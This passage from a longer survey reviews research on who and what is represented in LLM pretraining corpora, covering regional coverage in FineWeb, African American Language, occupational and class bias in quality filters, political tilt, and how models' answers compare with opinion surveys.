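The two corpora are FineWeb, which is English, and FineWeb-2, which covers the other languages. Together they contain 30.9 billion documents, which Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled by language, region and cultural topic. Their totals imply that FineWeb accounts for about 26 billion documents, or 84%. Part of FineWeb's lead comes from duplicates, because its builders removed them only within each crawl, while FineWeb-2's builders removed them across all crawls.

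The region labels come from web addresses alone. An ending such as .fr indicates France, as does a French section of an international company's site. Only 25.6% of documents received a region, mainly because endings such as .com fit any country. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample of addresses with high-confidence labels, the label matched the region declared on the page 41% of the time and the server's location 22% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a label shows where an author lives.

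To assign cultural labels, Al Ghussin and colleagues used software to sort each group's documents into topics and place every topic in one of 14 categories, such as knowledge, norms or dialects. Two people checked 100 topics and often disagreed. When they could settle on a category, the software's final choice matched it only 22% of the time. The document counts are more reliable, because when the researchers randomly reshuffled the labels to imitate this error rate, every combination of region and category still had far more than the 50 documents they required.

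An earlier version of the analysis found that several regions had neither training text nor cultural tests for some categories, and that the Caribbean had neither for any category. That version used all of FineWeb-2 but only a sample of FineWeb, so English appeared at about a fiftieth of its real size. Repeating the analysis on the full data eliminated the regional gaps in the text.

| Region | English documents, sample | English documents, full data | Documents in other main languages |
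|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 1.4 million | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Oceania | 13.8 million | 719 million | 0.3 million |
| Central America | 0.4 million | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Middle Africa | 0.4 million | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central Asia | 0.1 million | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

Anyone who audits a sample of a corpus can mistake the effects of sampling for gaps in the full corpus. Such samples are common because large corpora take a lot of computing to process, so their builders often publish smaller versions. If the sample shrinks some sources more than others, places that depend on those sources seem to be missing. Dividing each part's count by its sampling rate corrects for this, and is possible here because the researchers know the rate.

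The correction does not show that the corpus covers Caribbean people well. Most of them live in Cuba, Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico, where the main languages are Spanish and Haitian Creole, yet the great majority of the region's documents are in English. Some of those pages may be hotel listings or news for foreign readers. Fifty documents per category is a very low threshold for a region of more than 40 million people.

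Gaps also appear when documents are counted by both language and country. The corpora hold 1.33 billion English documents linked to Britain, or about 19 per resident. They hold 546 Chichewa documents linked to Malawi, a country of more than 20 million people where Chichewa is the most widely spoken language. The Malawi count may omit Chichewa pages on .com addresses, but the British count also omits many pages for this reason.

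Dividing a corpus by language alone would also hide differences between countries that share a language. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural categories in pairs of these countries, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones. Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were 0.079 apart, and Indian and American English were 0.071 apart. Random halves of the same country's documents were nearly always less than 0.002 apart. The distances between countries are small but far too large to be noise, so a model trained on plenty of Arabic text may still have little from Morocco.

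### African American Language in 12 corpora

Dialects are harder to detect than languages because two dialects of English share most of their words. Many African Americans, and some other people, speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks something that happens regularly.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 mostly English pretraining corpora. They used an existing classifier, trained on tweets to recognise words typical of places with many Black residents. It labelled 0.007% of documents as AAL, or seven in 100,000, in RedPajama, an open copy of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. In FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational text, the figure was 0.0009%. The highest share, 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, a large pool of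 lightly filtered web text.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the population of the United States, where about one person in eight is Black. This is a loose standard because the corpora contain English from all over the world, and people who speak AAL at home often write in what the paper calls White Mainstream English, the variety found in most newspapers and on Wikipedia. Comparing the corpora with each other is more informative. RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb-Edu both come from Common Crawl, yet the share labelled AAL differs about 200-fold between them. Much of the scarcity of AAL must therefore arise after the crawl.

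To check the classifier, three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4 and found no AAL features in most of them.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

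The more confident the classifier was, the less often the annotators agreed with it. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names, such as Lil Wayne. These lists resemble the vocabulary of the tweets but aren't sentences in any dialect. Annotators confirmed about 42% of these labels when the rows are weighted by their number of documents.

Correcting for this would lower the estimate of AAL's share of C4 from about 0.08% to 0.03%. But the annotators read only texts that the classifier had selected, so nobody knows how much AAL it missed, and the true share could be higher or lower than the published one. The classifier would need to have missed an enormous number of pages for the true share to be near one in eight.

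### Lyrics, advertisements and imitation

Some of the texts with real features of AAL come from hip hop lyrics rather than everyday speech or writing. In about 12% of the C4 documents labelled as AAL, Deas and colleagues found at least one run of eight tokens that also occurs in a collection of hip hop lyrics. They regard this as a minimum, because their collection is incomplete and a censored or respelled line would not match. The figure could also be too high, since eight tokens may be only five or six words and a common phrase can match by chance.

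Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are a performance. A model trained on African American Language (AAL) mainly through rap would learn much more about boasting and rivalry than about how an AAL speaker asks a doctor about a prescription.

The annotators also judged whether a native speaker was likely to have written each text. They thought this unlikely for 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features. Most of those texts did not seem human-written to them. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and posts from corporate social media accounts, one of which urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Another text was in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with AAL.

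The 51% may be too high, because in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators rated 21% of human-written AAL texts as unnatural or probably not human. If both checks are taken at face value, about 42 of every 100 C4 documents that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be AAL have features of AAL, and about 21 seem to come from someone who speaks it.

Text that resembles a group's language therefore need not come from that group. The classifier measures resemblance, as does any filter or audit that looks only at words. A builder who tried to raise the share of AAL by keeping the highest-scoring text would collect keyword lists and rappers' names first. Conversely, a Black lawyer's essay in mainstream English would score close to zero, even though it contains a Black writer's opinions.

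Deas and colleagues also asked whether the texts were suitable for a language model to produce. The annotators judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed on either question, and on stereotypes their agreement was no better than chance. The percentages are therefore little evidence about any particular text, but the disagreement is a reason not to let one person decide which texts are suitable.

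### A word list and 16 filters

C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this block list disproportionately removed African American Language (AAL). As a rough estimate from the counts in *Data Caricatures*, the list cut the whole corpus by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, and cut documents labelled as AAL by 37%, from 447,000 to 281,000.

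Annotators found fewer inappropriate and stereotyped texts in the filtered version, but the block list missed words that writers had respelled or censored with asterisks. Filtering also changed which kind of AAL remained. The missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common grammatical feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. Features of AAL vary by region and class, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may have affected some speakers more than others.

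Builders now filter text more with trained classifiers than with word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents labelled as African American Language (AAL) and an equal number labelled as mainstream English. Thirteen gave the AAL documents lower average scores, which makes builders more likely to discard them. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were filters trained to favor text resembling Wikipedia.

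This result is weaker than it looks. The test used only documents to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the labels in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAL" documents were lists of search terms, which a good filter should score low. The test shows how filters treat text that the classifier associates with Black Americans, which includes some AAL and a lot of other material.

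A second test avoided this problem by using AAL from known sources. It compared tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of recorded conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over both tweets and lyrics, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. The test did not include conversations in mainstream English, so it does not show whether the filters treat spoken AAL differently from mainstream speech.

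But hardly any such transcripts are on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter, because a filter cannot keep conversations that the crawler never found. They found that only 5% of the AAL texts in C4 came from sites listed in a directory of about 99,000 popular sites, and the matching sites were mostly entertainment sites.

Adding more AAL also carries risks. Builders who gather it without the speakers' consent may expose private conversations or teach models to imitate the dialect badly. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may still want to write to a chatbot in AAL and be understood, which requires training text from people who speak it.

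## Occupation, class and place: audits that trace pages to their authors

A web page's wording gives some clue to its author's language or dialect, but usually none to their job or income. Researchers studying occupation and class have therefore looked for unusual pages, such as those where people introduce themselves. Artists and designers are far more common on these pages than drivers or waiters. The classifiers that select training text also discard pages from some trades much more often than pages from others.

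### Ten million self-descriptions

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) searched 24 Common Crawl releases for English-language websites with a page labelled "about", "about me", "about us" or "bio". They found 10.3 million sites and paired each self-description with another random page from the same site. They used the self-description to identify who runs the site and the other page to see how filters treat that person's writing.

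Software classified about 2.6 million of the sites as belonging to individuals and the rest as belonging to organisations. To find people's roles, Lucy and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to recognise claims such as "I am a plumber and a father". The model found at least one role for 78% of the individuals, with an average of 5.5 roles on those pages. They then matched job titles to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Another program used place names in the self-descriptions to assign 63% of all sites to a country. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79% of the sites with a country label came from or operated in that country.

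The table compares individuals' sites with American employment. The last column gives approximate shares from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' two main employment surveys.

| Occupational family | Sites | Share of individuals' sites with a role | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.1 million | 55% | 1–2% |
| Production | 620,000 | 31% | 5–6% |
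| Community and social service | 452,000 | 22% | 2% |
| Computing and mathematics | 365,000 | 18% | 3–4% |
| Education and libraries | 308,000 | 15% | 6% |
| Transport and moving goods | Under 205,000 | Under 10% | 7–9% |
| Preparing and serving food | Under 205,000 | Under 10% | 5–9% |

A page that names several roles can count in several rows, so the site shares add up to more than 100%. Some words also belong to two families. "Designer" and "engineer" both count under production, so the 620,000 production sites are not evidence that factory workers are well covered. The sites also come from many countries, while the employment figures are American. But these problems are unlikely to explain why arts sites outnumber transport sites by more than five to one when American transport workers outnumber arts workers by at least three to one.

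Individual roles show the same skew. "Photographer" was a slightly more common role than "teacher", and the 50 most common roles included "songwriter" but not "nurse" or "farmer".

An About page is partly an advertisement. A freelance photographer needs one to find clients. A hospital nurse who posts on a forum every day has no such need, so *AboutMe*, which relies on these pages, would miss the nurse's posts. The data therefore describe people who run websites, who are only some of the people who write online.

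The sites are also concentrated in a few countries. Of the 6.5 million with a country label, about 3 million are American, or roughly one for every 110 people in the United States. India, where English is an official language, has 335,000, or about one for every 4,200 people.

### A few people write most of the text

Even among people who are online, some write far more than others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the sources that model builders have treated as good text. A relatively small number of editors wrote most of Wikipedia, and editors are disproportionately men and less likely to live in rural areas. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

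Reddit's votes also shaped OpenWebText, an open copy of the corpus used to train OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The largest sources were mainly British and American news outlets, whose staff are not a cross-section of the public either. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff.

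Direct evidence on class is weaker. Surveys of internet users have linked creating content to education and social status, but the best-known ones are more than ten years old, and posting habits have changed considerably since.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI chose a reference set of text that it regarded as good, made up of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. It then trained a classifier to distinguish this text from a random sample of the crawl. The classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase, which is positive if the phrase is typical of the reference set and negative if it is typical of the crawl. A page's score is

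$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_k \beta_k x_k\right)}}$$

where $x_k$ measures how often phrase $k$ occurs on the page, $\beta_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If the two training samples are the same size, the score of an ideal classifier would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how likely such a page is in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose "call for a free estimate" appears on one page in 10,000 in the reference set and on 20 in 10,000 in the crawl. Judged by that phrase alone, a page that contains it scores 1/21, or about 5%, even if its advice on damp walls is excellent.

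The builder then discards every page that scores below a cut-off, or keeps each page with a probability that rises with its score. A strict cut-off makes small differences in average score matter more, because a group can lose most of its pages when they score only slightly below it.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description. It correctly identified whether a text came from the reference set or the crawl 92% of the time. To test whether its scores reflected quality, they compared them with other people's judgements. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. Scores for essays from an English-language exam depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' grade, and essays about advertising scored highest. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

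### Whose pages the filters removed

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the random pages from the *AboutMe* sites. Four were GPT-3-style classifiers that differed only in their reference set. For each filter, they identified which roles would keep the largest share of their pages if a builder kept only the top 10% of all pages, and which would lose the largest share if the builder removed only the bottom 10%. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would keep about 10% of every role's pages in the first case and remove about 10% in the second.

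| Reference set | Kept most often in the top 10% | Removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
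| Wikipedia | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The choice of reference set explains many of these differences. Filters that use Reddit-linked pages as their reference favour programmers, while those that use Wikipedia favour classical musicians. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters may be selecting for subject matter. In their statistical model of the GPT-3 classifier's scores, sites about news scored about one standard deviation higher than sites about cleaning and repair, with length and region held constant. The model's features together explained only 12% of the variation in scores, so occupation and topic are far from determining how a page scores.

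A group can also have a high removal rate and still be common. The counts behind the table's first row imply that the sample had about 31,000 realtors' sites and 3,800 correspondents' sites. If a filter removed 24% of the realtors' pages, the rest would still outnumber all the correspondents' pages by about six to one.

Many small businesses' pages consist of a phone number and some sales talk, so removing them loses little of what home inspectors know or think. But pages with more substance did not always score higher. Lucy and colleagues looked separately at pages that used a lot of a role's own vocabulary. These pages scored even higher for roles that a filter already scored highly, but for the lowest-scoring roles, trade vocabulary either made no difference or lowered the score further. A home inspector who writes in detail about inspecting homes may therefore score no higher than one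 who only advertises.

Occupations that Americans rated as more prestigious in surveys scored somewhat higher on all four classifiers. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3–5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary had no significant relationship with any of the four scores.

The GPT-3 classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth but only 8% of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations would score higher because they can afford editors. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. Individuals also scored higher within most topics, so subject alone does not explain the difference. A country's national income did not predict its scores. A few filters showed a weak relationship, but it disappeared when Lucy and colleagues left out China, which has a very large economy and is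 one of the most heavily filtered countries.

English pages from Asia scored low on several filters, mainly those that identify language. CLD2, Common Crawl's language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix languages, and on others the software misidentified the names of people and products as foreign text. Subject matter also contributes, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites are about industrial equipment and similar products. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language identifiers after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length.

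### School newspapers and home values

*AboutMe* has no data on the wealth or education of the people who wrote its pages. Gururangan and colleagues studied class using American high school newspapers, whose articles can be linked to census data through the school's address. They collected 910,000 articles published by 1,410 schools between 2010 and 2019 and scored them with their copy of the GPT-3 classifier.

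Newspapers scored higher when the school was larger and its area was more urban, wealthier and better educated. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was one point higher on a 100-point scale where the median home value was twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher.

Advantages tend to come together. One school might have 2,000 students in a county that is 10% rural, where half of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 500 students in a county that is 90% rural, where 16% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. The model predicts a gap of about 11 points between their newspapers. Contrary to the general pattern, newspapers from public schools scored 1.5 points higher than those from private schools.

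An article's topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The analysis of schools did not adjust for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may reflect differences in what their newspapers cover. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between newspapers.

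The study also measures the wealth of places rather than of individual authors. It counts a poor student at a school in a rich suburb as living in an area with expensive homes, and a teacher may have rewritten the student's article. But it is one of the few audits that connect a filter's scores to wealth.

### What audits of newer classifiers find

Since 2024, many builders have used a language model to judge pages instead of comparing them with Wikipedia. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model, trained on those ratings, then scored the rest of the corpus. The usual cut-off is 3. Cut-offs can also tighten during training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in its later phases on the top half of pages by educational score, and then on the top 35%.

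Among audits of this kind of classifier, *QuRating* (2024) comes closest to identifying authors, because it used the *AboutMe* sites. A language model compared pairs of texts on four criteria, and a smaller model trained on the results scored every page. Selecting 10% of pages for the expertise they require kept 22% of postdoctoral fellows' pages, but 7% of florists' and 6% of quilters'. Selecting for facts and trivia kept 6% of manicurists' pages. Selecting for educational value kept 17% of classroom teachers' pages and 7% of drummers'.

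These retention rates were slightly more even than those of the older filters, partly because *QuRating* added randomness to the selection, which gave low-scoring pages some chance of being kept. When it took only the highest-scoring 10%, the disparities grew much larger. FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed cut-off, so the rates from the randomized selection may not be a good guide to its disparities.

The jobs that two of the criteria disfavored are mostly ones that women traditionally do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found a different pattern in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which looks at the people whom pages mention. A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed far less text overall, but usually a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. Both patterns can hold, because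 a woman may write about a famous man.

The available audits of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another widely used corpus, sort pages by subject and style. DCLM's classifier learned from a reference set mostly of conversations with GPT-4. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divided a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats and measured what each corpus's classifier selected. Both classifiers increased the share of text about science, health, history and politics. DCLM's kept more comment sections, creative writing and pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's.

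Wettig and colleagues then trained a model on pages chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topic and format that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects. This model achieved 84% of the average improvement in test scores that the classifier had produced, so much of the classifier's effect comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. For DCLM the figure was 35%.

Whether that change helps depends on the test. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a small model's score on an exam covering many academic subjects rose from 30.3% to 34.3%, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. Wettig and colleagues predicted that a mixture with more text about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty would suit HellaSwag. The older filters often removed such pages, so even a builder who cares only about performance may have a reason to keep them. *Edu-QuRating* (2026),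 which tests a new educational classifier, likewise reports its best average on general tasks from mixing the selected text with DCLM.

Style also affects the scores that newer classifiers give. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. A mechanic who explains a repair well but informally may therefore score lower than someone who gives the same explanation in an encyclopedic tone. Human raters scored 100 of the documents 0.77 points lower than the language model did, but these were documents whose scores had changed most in the rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

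*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality classifiers work mainly by discarding poor text, and that the text they keep need not look much like the reference set. This is somewhat reassuring about coverage, because it suggests that not all training text needs to resemble an encyclopedia. But the paper also finds that classifiers can pick up irrelevant features, such as a document's length. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier ranked every question from two standard exams for language models in the top 5% of a web corpus. A classifier that favours exam questions may raise test scores partly by letting more of the test questions into the training data.

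These audits don't show how the leading commercial models' data filters treat pages written by florists or home inspectors. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only in general terms, if at all.

### What workers never write down

A roofer may be able to feel that a board underfoot is about to give way, but could hardly explain how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Other knowledge is easy to put into words but can be risky to publish. Care workers know which rules everyone skips on a short-staffed night, and hotel cleaners warn each other about particular managers. Employers also keep many of their written procedures on internal networks that crawlers can't reach.

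There is very little evidence on how much is missing, but *AboutMe* offers a partial view of trades that communicate through pictures. One of its ten filters was a set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model to remove pages that are too short or repetitive. These rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 38% of illustrators', but only 16% of counsellors'. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of low-scoring pages from fashion sites and online shops, and found mostly product names and specifications. The original pages probably relied on photographs, which are left out of a text corpus.

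Measuring the gap for a whole occupation would require a list, compiled without using the web, of what its members know and believe. A researcher could interview people in several trades, write down their practical judgements and opinions, and search a corpus for matches. The search might find more than *AboutMe* suggests, because repair forums, manuals and transcripts of instructional videos contain a lot of trade knowledge that rarely appears on personal websites.

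Workers' opinions about a job may be harder to find than instructions for doing it. Thousands of pages explain how to clean a hotel room, and managers, equipment suppliers and guests wrote many of them. A model trained on those pages could describe the job accurately but give a poor estimate of how many rooms cleaners consider a fair day's work.

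## Political content and survey answers: comparing corpora, models and people

Tracing pages to their authors shows who wrote a corpus, but not which opinions it contains. To study those opinions, some researchers compare the political content of a corpus with the answers of models trained on it, and others compare models' answers with people's survey answers. Both comparisons show skews, but neither proves on its own that text is missing, because prompt wording and training after pretraining can also skew a model's answers.

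### Left- and right-leaning text

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four pretraining corpora, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers did the same for two post-training datasets of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

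| Data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

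More than 93% of the documents in every dataset were neutral. Many left- and right-leaning documents covered the same subjects, such as the federal government and China. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

Labelling errors could move the ratio either way. On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may understate the tilt. But it also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. This error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as political in total. But most pages are neutral, so even a 2% error rate would account for about a third of the documents labelled left or right. A second test, on 145 web documents, gave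 better results but included no neutral documents, so it could not measure how often the classifier labels neutral pages as political.

As a separate check, Ceron and colleagues counted politically labelled documents from 94 major American news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, count as left-leaning, so the result would have been nearly the same if every outlet had contributed equally. A crawler that missed none of these outlets would therefore still reproduce much of the tilt.

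An even split would not necessarily be representative either. If most people want stricter environmental rules, a corpus that mirrored the public would contain more documents supporting them than opposing them. The classifier's instructions also defined left and right in American party terms, with "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. A ratio of 1.77 therefore measures a corpus's balance by American standards, and only a survey of the target population could show whether that balance is a coverage error.

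Left-leaning news outlets block AI crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, so opt-outs may make newer corpora tilt less to the left. Dolma 3 is newer than RefinedWeb and the Pile and tilts less, but its builders also chose and filtered their sources differently, which could explain the difference.

### A correlation over eight issues

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues asked the models about 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers varied the wording, sampled up to 2,160 answers per statement, and combined the answers into a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) for each of eight policy issues.

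The score for a dataset is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by the sum of the two. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54. On restricting migration, 459 were in favour and 533 against, for a score of −0.07.

The scores of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, five of which are stages of OLMo 3. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon2, the correlation was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often gave no valid answer, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

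The way the issues are worded also raises the correlation. Support is the left-leaning position on four of them, such as expanding welfare, and the right-leaning position on the other four, such as restricting migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on welfare and negative scores on migration, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

Suppose a corpus and a model have the following scores on issues where support leans left, and the negatives of those scores on issues where support leans right.

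| Issue | Corpus | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Environment | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Civil rights | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Foreign policy | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The correlation is zero among these four issues and 0.9 over all eight. The 0.88 is therefore good evidence that models and corpora lean in the same direction, but weak evidence that a model's position on a given issue follows the amount of text for and against it. Law and order had the weakest score in most of the datasets and most of the models, which does suggest a closer match.

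Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training data do not overlap, which rules out shared documents as an explanation for the result. But the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2 would probably have matched the Pile almost as well as its own corpus. They call their findings associative. To show that the text causes the lean, researchers have to change the text and train again, as they have done in experiments with state media.

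### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared corpora, models and people on more questions in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They used a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases, about subjects such as abortion and voting rights, in which at least 1,500 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the Court. They put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for keywords such as "lethal injection" and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling.

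Two of the eight models, both OLMo, were trained on the same corpus that Xu and colleagues searched, an earlier version of Dolma. Their answers correlated with the corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans. A model that merely leaned left would probably have matched the Democrats, so this suggests a more specific link to the text than a shared political direction. Even a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation between cases unexplained.

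The other models fit the pattern less well. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. GPT-4o matched Dolma and RedPajama, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. As with Ceron and colleagues' corpora, a match does not show which text a model learned from.

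Both studies relied on language models to judge the documents. On 80 documents that people also labelled, Llama 3 70B's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with theirs. If a model tends to classify ambiguous documents as agreeing with its own position, and other models share that position, a corpus will seem closer to the models than it is. Human ratings of a larger sample would help rule this out.

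### Scoring a model against a survey

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for comparing models with people. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which covers more than 60 countries. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, describe how each benchmark scores the match between models' answers and people's.

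OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with $K$ ordered options, the similarity is

$$1-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{people}}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. GlobalOpinionQA subtracts from 1 the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options:

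$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, $Q_k$ is the share of model answers that are option $k$, and $M_k$ is the average of $P_k$ and $Q_k$.

Suppose everyone in a survey chooses "strongly agree" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses "agree" has a similarity of 0.67 on OpinionQA, and one that always chooses "strongly disagree" has 0. On GlobalOpinionQA, both models score equally badly. Researchers find out whom a model resembles by computing its similarity to each group or country and comparing the results.

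The early results are now mostly of historical interest. According to Wang's summary in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of models trained on human feedback were closest to those of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers resembled those of people in some countries, mostly Western ones, more than others. Naming a country in the prompt changed the answers but did not make them match those of people in that country.

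*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that the opinions of OpenAI's models in OpinionQA matched those of people demographically similar to the annotators paid to write or rate answers during post-training. This suggests that the skew doesn't come only from web data.

A model can also score high on similarity without telling groups apart at all. If 40% of young people and 60% of old people agree with a statement, a model that gives 50% for both groups scores 0.9 for each. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this failure, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other traits, and asked each model to answer as a member of each group.

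The median similarity was about 0.83. The researchers then checked whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the models' answers. The median score was about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models produced at least as much difference between groups as the survey did, but between the wrong groups. Fine-tuning models on Mexican survey answers brought their average closer to Mexico's but did not make them better at reproducing the differences among Mexicans.

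### Simulated respondents

The idea of simulating voters is older than language models. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* describes how John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign used a "People Machine" that pooled opinion polls, sorted voters into 480 types and estimated how each type would react to a policy change.

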